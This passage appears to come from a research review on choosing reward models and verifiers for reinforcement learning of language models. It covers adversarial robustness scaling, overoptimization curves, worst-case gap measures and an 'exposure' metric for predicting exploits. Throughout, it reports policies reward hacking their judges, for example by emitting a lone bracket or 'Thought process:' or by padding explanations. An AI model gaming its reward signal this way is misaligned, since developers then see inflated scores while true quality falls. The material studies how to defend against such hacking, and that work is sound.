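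Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of ordinary and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or rose, much as it did for the hardened reward models. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took more computing power, and they used more in total to reach the same robustness.

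Attackers can also use more computing power. For a given model size, Howe and colleagues compared the computing power used for adversarial training with the amount an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate on spam. When the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before.

Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, although the attacker still had the advantage at every size tested. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. This extrapolation assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method.

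*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) later measured more precisely how much compute is needed to defend against a fixed attack. It reports that the compute needed to keep GCG's success rate below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows faster than that, so the compute needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest model size to 0.03% at the largest. This agrees with Howe and colleagues, since a larger model can need more compute to defend in total but less relative to its pretraining compute.

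Both studies also found limits to how far the training generalizes. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no model of any size reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack that adds random tokens. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, robustness to text at the end of an input carried over fairly well to text inserted near the end, especially for larger models, but not reliably to text at the beginning. A policy has more freedom than these attacks because it writes the whole response.

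### Spending more on each verdict

A developer can also give a judge more computing power per use, usually by letting it reason for longer. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) suggesting that this reliably improves a language model's robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports a more conditional claim for models that also take images as input, which is that the extra computation helps against attacks if training has prepared the model to apply its security instructions to the attacked input. Improving a model's results on ordinary inputs doesn't necessarily improve its results under attack.

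The same paper cites evidence that longer reasoning can increase the risk when an attacker can see the reasoning or when the model acts autonomously. Reasoning also helped reward judges until a policy learned to misdirect that reasoning. Longer reasoning gives a judge more chances to notice a trick, but it doesn't add information missing from the judge's training and instructions.

### Larger reward models and overoptimization

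Attacks on fixed inputs leave out the feedback between a judge and a policy. Gao and colleagues included it in their gold-judge experiments, where they varied the size of the smaller reward models and the amount of data they learned from. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where the corresponding formula for best-of-n has $\beta d$ in place of $\beta \log d$. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. It can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there would be infinite.

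Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted new results with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats from the reference policy.

In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely changed with reward model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data, so they interpret this fall as a gain in robustness. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79 after 20 nats. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.24 and moves it to 41 nats.

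More data also helped reward models of every size, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they were barely better than chance. Above that number, larger models generally improved faster. Showing a model the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, whether that loss resulted from model size or the amount of data. They found weak evidence for this with best-of-1,000 sampling. If this holds, judges that fit ordinary pairs better are also safer to optimize against, which is the opposite of the third claim. But these judges all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold judge, so the relationship could easily fail to hold among the judges on a leaderboard.

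The gold judge also had the same architecture as the reward models, so larger reward models may share more of its errors. Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could prevent their results from applying to human preferences.

### Larger image scorers

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of model size by training image scorers with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters from vision-language models. Each scorer takes two images for the same prompt, and its reward is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other. They then trained two generators with ReFL, a gradient method that Kim and Sim also used, and human evaluators checked whether the generated images showed what the prompt described.

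| Scorer | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, other datasets | Prompt match, FLUX.1-dev | Prompt match, Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The largest scorer was the most accurate, and both generators produced their best images with it. Size mattered much more than the form of the reward. At 8 billion parameters, replacing an ordinary numerical score with the comparison raised Seedream's result by only 0.9 points.

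Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on unfamiliar datasets predicts the outcome better than accuracy on familiar data. For Seedream, the correlation with the final score is 0.89 for unfamiliar data and 0.82 for familiar data, but for FLUX it is 0.75 for unfamiliar data and 0.88 for familiar data. These correlations come from only five scorers, which is too few to show which measure predicts better.

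They also conclude that large scorers resist reward hacking, because rewards kept varying late in training with the 26-billion-parameter scorer but hardly varied with the smallest ones. Low variance can mean that the generator has settled on one kind of image that always scores well, but it can also mean that the scorer can't tell good images apart or that most of the images are now good. High variance doesn't rule out reward hacking, as the experiments with RM-Gemma-2B showed for text.

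Tracking the human ratings throughout training would be a better test. The final ratings show that the larger scorers were more useful. But the ratings measure how well images match their prompts, so they could miss the distorted bodies and garish colours that other scorers failed to penalize.

### When the policy grows too

In most of these experiments, the judge or classifier grows while its opponent stays the same. Scaling up the opponent too can cancel the benefit. Suppose the policy produces an exploit against a larger judge once in 10 million responses instead of once in a million. If training also samples ten times as many responses, the chance of finding an exploit is the same as before.

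A larger policy might find exploits faster even without more samples. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. This held for reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. Later experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Wang had mostly similar results. If policy size has so little effect, developers who enlarge both the policy and the judge keep the full benefit of the larger judge.

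The result was different for image generators, although it concerns the benefit of a better judge more than the risk of exploitation. Wu and colleagues compared Seedream with a version about one-fifth its size. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter scorer with the 26-billion-parameter one raised the larger generator's score by 3.2 points and the smaller one's by 1.8. They infer that larger generators need larger scorers to reach their potential. A weak scorer may not detect the improvements a strong generator can make, just as some verifiers fail to detect the subtler mistakes of stronger language models.

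None of these comparisons covers a policy that can model its judge well enough to manipulate it deliberately. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be capable of that, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies that are. A more informative experiment would train several sizes of policy against several sizes of judge, with enough sampling for the largest policies to find rare exploits. It would also need a gold judge that the largest policy can't exploit, which gets harder to provide as the policy improves.

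## Can worst-case accuracy over reachable responses be used to choose a judge?

Few developers can run an experiment of that size before choosing a judge, so they need a measure they can apply to each candidate. Clean accuracy misses the exploits that matter most. An obvious alternative is a judge's worst-case performance over the policies that training might produce.

### Defining the worst case

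Let $\Pi_d$ be the set of all policies within $d$ nats of the reference policy, and let $g(y) = r(y) - r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)$ be the amount by which the judge overrates a response. Two natural measures are the judge's lowest accuracy and its largest average gap over this set:

$$A(d) = \min_{\pi\in\Pi_d} P_{y\sim\pi}(\text{judge is right}), \qquad G(d) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi_d} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[g(y)]$$

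For a judge that gives right-or-wrong verdicts, the lowest accuracy adds nothing to clean accuracy. Suppose the judge is wrong about a share $e$ of the reference policy's responses. The cheapest way to raise that share to $q$, in terms of divergence, is to multiply the probability of every misjudged response by the same factor. The largest possible $q$ therefore solves

$$q\log\frac{q}{e} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-e} = d,$$

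until it reaches 1 at $d = \log(1/e)$. Only $e$ and $d$ appear in this equation. At 1 nat, judges with clean accuracies of 99.99%, 99% and 93% have lowest accuracies of 84.5%, 64.3% and 38.4%, and no value of $d$ reverses their order. The measure would prefer Judge A to Judge B even under the pressure at which exploits took over Judge A's policy.

The largest gap does add information, because it depends on how much the judge overrates each response. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (2026), a paper on control theory, uses a standard formula for the largest average within a KL limit. Applied to a judge's gap, it gives

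$$G(d) = \inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{\theta d + \theta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{g(y)/\theta}\big]\Big\}.$$

The worst policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{g(y)/\theta}$. This has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum, with the judge's error in place of its score. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) gives the matching formula for the lowest average.

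$G(d)$ can be estimated from a sample of the reference policy's responses, but the estimate can never exceed the largest gap in that sample. If the sample contains no exploit, the estimate won't reveal one at any distance. Assumptions about rare errors could help. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that if a reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ within $d$ nats. The same limit applies to a gap with such tails. However, the gap's ordinary standard deviation can't be used as $\sigma$, because it can be far too small. For example, an exploit with a gap of 1 and a probability of one in 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 0.01 but requires a $\sigma$ of about 0.23.

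$G(d)$ also covers policies that no training run would produce. A judge might score a worthless response 0.5 and right answers 1. A policy that wrote only the worthless response would have a gap of 0.5, but training would favour the right answers instead. Wahi therefore distinguishes the largest gap in a set of policies from the gap that an optimizer runs into while it raises the score. For choosing a judge $j$, the more useful set is $\mathcal{R}_j(d)$, the policies that a given training method produces against that judge within $d$ nats:

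$$G_j(d) = \max_{\pi\in\mathcal{R}_j(d)}\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\big\}$$

Subtracting the reference policy's gap, which Wahi also suggests, removes any constant overestimate, which is harmless.

A developer might instead require that hacking be impossible within the set. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that this requirement is too strict, even for the set of all policies whose judge score is close to the maximum. The only judges that pass either score all those policies equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does. Imperfect judges can pass on a finite list of policies. For example, suppose a robot chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A judge that gives no credit for one room never scores a worse choice above a better one, but a judge that gives no credit for two rooms scores cleaning only the third above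 cleaning both of the others. The paper suggests that future work weight hackability by how likely optimization is to encounter the policies involved.

### Judges that fail everywhere and judges that teach nothing

If $d$ has no limit, worst-case accuracy can't distinguish one learned judge from another. Almost every learned judge makes an error somewhere, and a single error brings its worst-case accuracy to zero.

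Robustness alone is no better as a goal. A judge that scores every response 0 can't be exploited because it never overrates anything, but a policy can't learn from it either.

In early writing on worst-case performance, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that a model should always behave acceptably and also achieve a high reward on average. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes this condition. Christiano was concerned about trained models that do well in general but fail badly on some input, and a judge with a rare exploit has the same problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, now treats the frequency of catastrophic behaviour as a quantity to estimate and then reduce by training.

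### Two rules for choosing

Christiano's condition suggests choosing the judge with the highest clean accuracy among those whose gap stays under a cap. An alternative from decision theory is *minimax regret*. At each level of training, a judge's regret is how much worse its policy turns out than the policy from the best available judge. Minimax regret picks the judge whose largest regret across those levels is smallest.

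Suppose a developer has three judges and may train either moderately or heavily. Quality and judge scores both run from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Clean accuracy | Gap, moderate | Gap, heavy | True quality, moderate | True quality, heavy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96% | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| D | 92% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| E | 84% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

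Minimax regret and a gap cap of 0.20 both select Judge D. With a cap of 0.10, only Judge E qualifies, although its policy is worse than Judge D's at both levels of training. If the developer rules out heavy training, every judge's gap is within 0.10, and both rules select Judge C, the most accurate.

The cap suits cases in which an exploited judge could do serious harm, because the developer can set it without knowing how the other judges perform. But the rule then uses clean accuracy as a proxy for usefulness, and a policy can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate judge. Minimax regret measures usefulness directly, but it requires training a policy against every judge and measuring each policy's true quality. It also depends on the list of candidates, because a new judge that does very well at one level raises the regret of all the others at that level, which can change their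 ranking.

### Estimating the gap

Each rule needs an estimate of how far the judge overrates the policies that training produces. Developers have four main ways to get one:

| Method | Main cost | Trusted labels | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n at rising n | About $e^{d+1}$ samples per prompt to reach $d$ nats | One per prompt for each n | Too low beyond the distance sampled |
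| A policy trained to find failures | A training run per judge, repeated after each repair | Enough to confirm that the finds are bad | Too high for ordinary training, too low for exploits it misses |
| A suite of known exploits | Scoring a few hundred or thousand responses | Few, because the responses are bad by design | Too low for new exploits, too high for those the policy never writes |
| Gold-judge audits of checkpoints | A full training run per judge | Some at every checkpoint | Too low if the run is short or the gold judge shares the errors |

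Best-of-n is the easiest method to start with. When true quality rises with n and then falls, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point a hacking threshold. Wahi notes that true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, so the part of the curve a developer has measured doesn't determine the rest. Measuring further also quickly becomes impractical, since going from 10 nats to 20 would raise the number of samples per prompt from about 60,000 to more than a billion.

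A policy trained to find failures, as in Adv-RM, searches much further, but its results can make a judge look unsafe when it works well in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for short texts that fooled a judge and then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. The fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused across two datasets. But a new search found texts that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so they would have looked unsafe if that search had been the only test.

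Audits during training come closest to measuring $G_j(d)$, because they examine the policies that training with the judge actually produced. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends keeping the full record of what the model did, so that developers can return to old runs when they have new questions. A language model can read some of these records for them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an auditing agent with no information about the judge flagged all six hacked runs.

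### Predicting which exploit a policy finds first

A suite of known exploits, such as HARVE's benchmark, costs the least but leaves out how often the policy would write such responses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two. They define a pattern's *exposure* as the expected number of accepted exploits per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

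Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of the starting policy's responses and that the judge accepts on 63% of problems has an exposure of about 6.5.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges, and tracked 14 patterns such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how well each measure identified the pattern the policy exploited first. It also gives each measure's AUC (the chance that it ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one) over the 24 runs with the four main judges.

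| Measure before training | First exploit identified, of 12 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's clean accuracy | – | 0.379 |

For clean accuracy, the calculation treats less accurate judges as riskier, so an AUC below 0.5 means that the policy exploited the more accurate judges more often. Four judges provide only weak evidence for a general trend, but one comparison is clear. Two of the judges were the same 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from Huang and colleagues' study, before and after fine-tuning. On the harder problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one of three, although the fine-tuned version was more accurate (97.9% compared with 93.3%). The fine-tuned version accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the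 original. Each pair of runs began from the same policy, so differences in the starting policy can't explain the result.

In Lyu and colleagues' runs with the four main judges, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. The most relevant result for choosing a judge is that this threshold correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit the judge in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges, which had been held back. Auditing the judges took about 12 GPU hours in total, while a single training run took 4.8 on average. Estimating the policy's rates took 4,000 responses, about 5% of what one run generates.

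These predictions worked in a setting that made exploits unusually easy to find. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy matched any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to produce each pattern in 0.3% to 4% of its responses. Without this fine-tuning, it exploited nothing in 300 training steps. Six further runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure identified the first exploit in all six. An estimate from 4,000 responses would almost certainly miss an exploit that starts at one in a million.

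Exposure also depends on the prompts. All the exploitation happened on problems that the original policy solved in only one or two of eight attempts. GRPO gives an accepted response more weight when few others in its group pass, so each accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on these problems as on easy ones. A developer who estimates exposure only on easy prompts could approve a judge that fails on hard ones.

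Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched from the first pattern to one that the judge accepted more often. Blocking known exploits one by one didn't help much. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, the policy exploited another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

### Overpaying and underpaying

The gap $g$ can be positive or negative, and a policy gains only from responses that the judge overrates. The access-control experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* are the cleanest test of this distinction because they measure true quality exactly. The table gives each verifier's *selection error* before training, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The starting policy had a true quality of 0.731.

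| Verifier | Direction of error | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Misreads 5% of facts at random | Underpays | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | Underpays | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | Underpays | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Ignores irrelevant facts | Overpays | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the facts suffice | Overpays | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
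| Checks only the decision | Overpays | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Where a row has two values, they come from two training runs. The policy exploited the two verifiers that gave full credit to padded explanations. It didn't exploit the random errors, but with enough of them it ended up about equally bad. The developer would have seen different scores, though. The verifier that ignored irrelevant facts scored the final policy at 0.974, when its true quality was 0.692. With the verifier that misread 15% of facts, one run ended with an average training score of 0.515, below the policy's true quality of 0.678. When a verifier scores responses too high, a failed run can look successful, which is a good reason to put the cap on over-scoring. But a judge can pass that cap and still make the policy worse, so the developer has to check true quality as well.

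The verifier in the last row shows that giving responses too much reward doesn't always lead to exploitation. Almost every response had the right decision, so nearly all got full marks, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal. In practice, the verifier behaved much like the judge with a constant score.

A large gap can also be harmless. A verifier that used outdated rules underrated explanations by more than 0.3 on average, yet its policies reached 0.875 and 0.840 because it still ranked explanations almost correctly. Gupta and Joshi describe a harmless case of excess reward, in which incomplete software tests raised the training reward by about eight points without affecting held-out accuracy. The false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps, apparently because the policy had no simple way to trigger them.

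In one set of arithmetic experiments from Gupta and Joshi's review, the damage tracked the product of how often the policy initially produced a trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. That product is close to Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure. Clean accuracy still has some use as a coarse filter. In another study from the review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

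Gupta and Joshi warn that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, while the responses a verifier scores during training keep changing. Fixed tests may therefore understate how often a policy produces exploits, though they note that nobody had measured this directly in reinforcement learning. They recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately, on the policy's own responses, at both the start and the end of training.

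### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no exploit gives only a lower limit on the gap, and chance can make that limit very low. With one judge in Gupta and Joshi's review, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed. At that rate, a developer who trains one policy has a 50% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Five runs would all be clean only 3% of the time, but few developers train five policies for every judge they consider.

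A clean result also applies only to the policy that produced it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, at first showed no clear damage from training against the verifier that checked only whether the facts sufficed. The researchers then gave the model more fine-tuning before this training, which raised its starting quality from 0.672 to 0.764. With the same verifier, its true quality now ended up 0.087 lower than with exact rewards, compared with 0.017 lower before, because the better policy could reach the verifier's exploit. Developers therefore need to repeat the estimate whenever they switch to a stronger policy.

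The size of the damage is harder to predict than its direction. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, each unit of selection error that reached the policy's updates did less than a third as much damage as before. Such an audit may be able to rank judges, but a developer can't rely on it to predict how much quality a policy will lose.

### Objections

One objection is that a KL limit is the wrong boundary. Kwa and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed errors allow an enormous gap even when the KL divergence is close to zero. Bounding the judge's scores prevents this, so the developer should fix the bounds before measuring the gap. Restricting the set to policies that training produces also makes the criterion depend less on KL divergence.

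Others may find the worst case too pessimistic, since a policy never finds most of the exploits it could reach. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that worst-case reasoning is appropriate when something is optimizing against you. Training optimizes against a judge's overestimates but not against its errors in general, so the argument covers only overestimates. The experiments with verifiers that give too little reward fit this narrower claim. A comment in the discussion of that piece suggests measuring performance at a chosen percentile, between the average and the worst case. For judges, this could mean comparing the gap in the worst tenth of training runs. That would be less sensitive to one freak result but would take far more runs than most developers can afford.

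If developers keep the judge that does best on a list of known exploits, they favour judges whose training happened to include that list. Wahi argues more generally that test results leak into a system whenever developers repeatedly use them to decide what to select or when to stop. Developers can avoid this by keeping one evaluation untouched until the end, which for judges should include a new search for exploits.

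The hardest objection to answer is that the criterion requires knowledge of true quality, and a developer with a trustworthy gold judge could simply train against it. Part of the reply is that checking a judge takes fewer trusted verdicts than training does. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 answers every 10 steps, which takes about 6,200 trusted verdicts over 300 steps, while training on the gold judge would take 76,800. Mixing a few trusted rewards into training is not an easy substitute. In an arithmetic experiment from Gupta and Joshi's review, the policy still collapsed when an exact verifier was used on every tenth step, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Gold verdicts may therefore be more useful for rejecting bad judges than for training. They can't expose exploits that also fool the gold judge, which a stronger policy is more likely to find.
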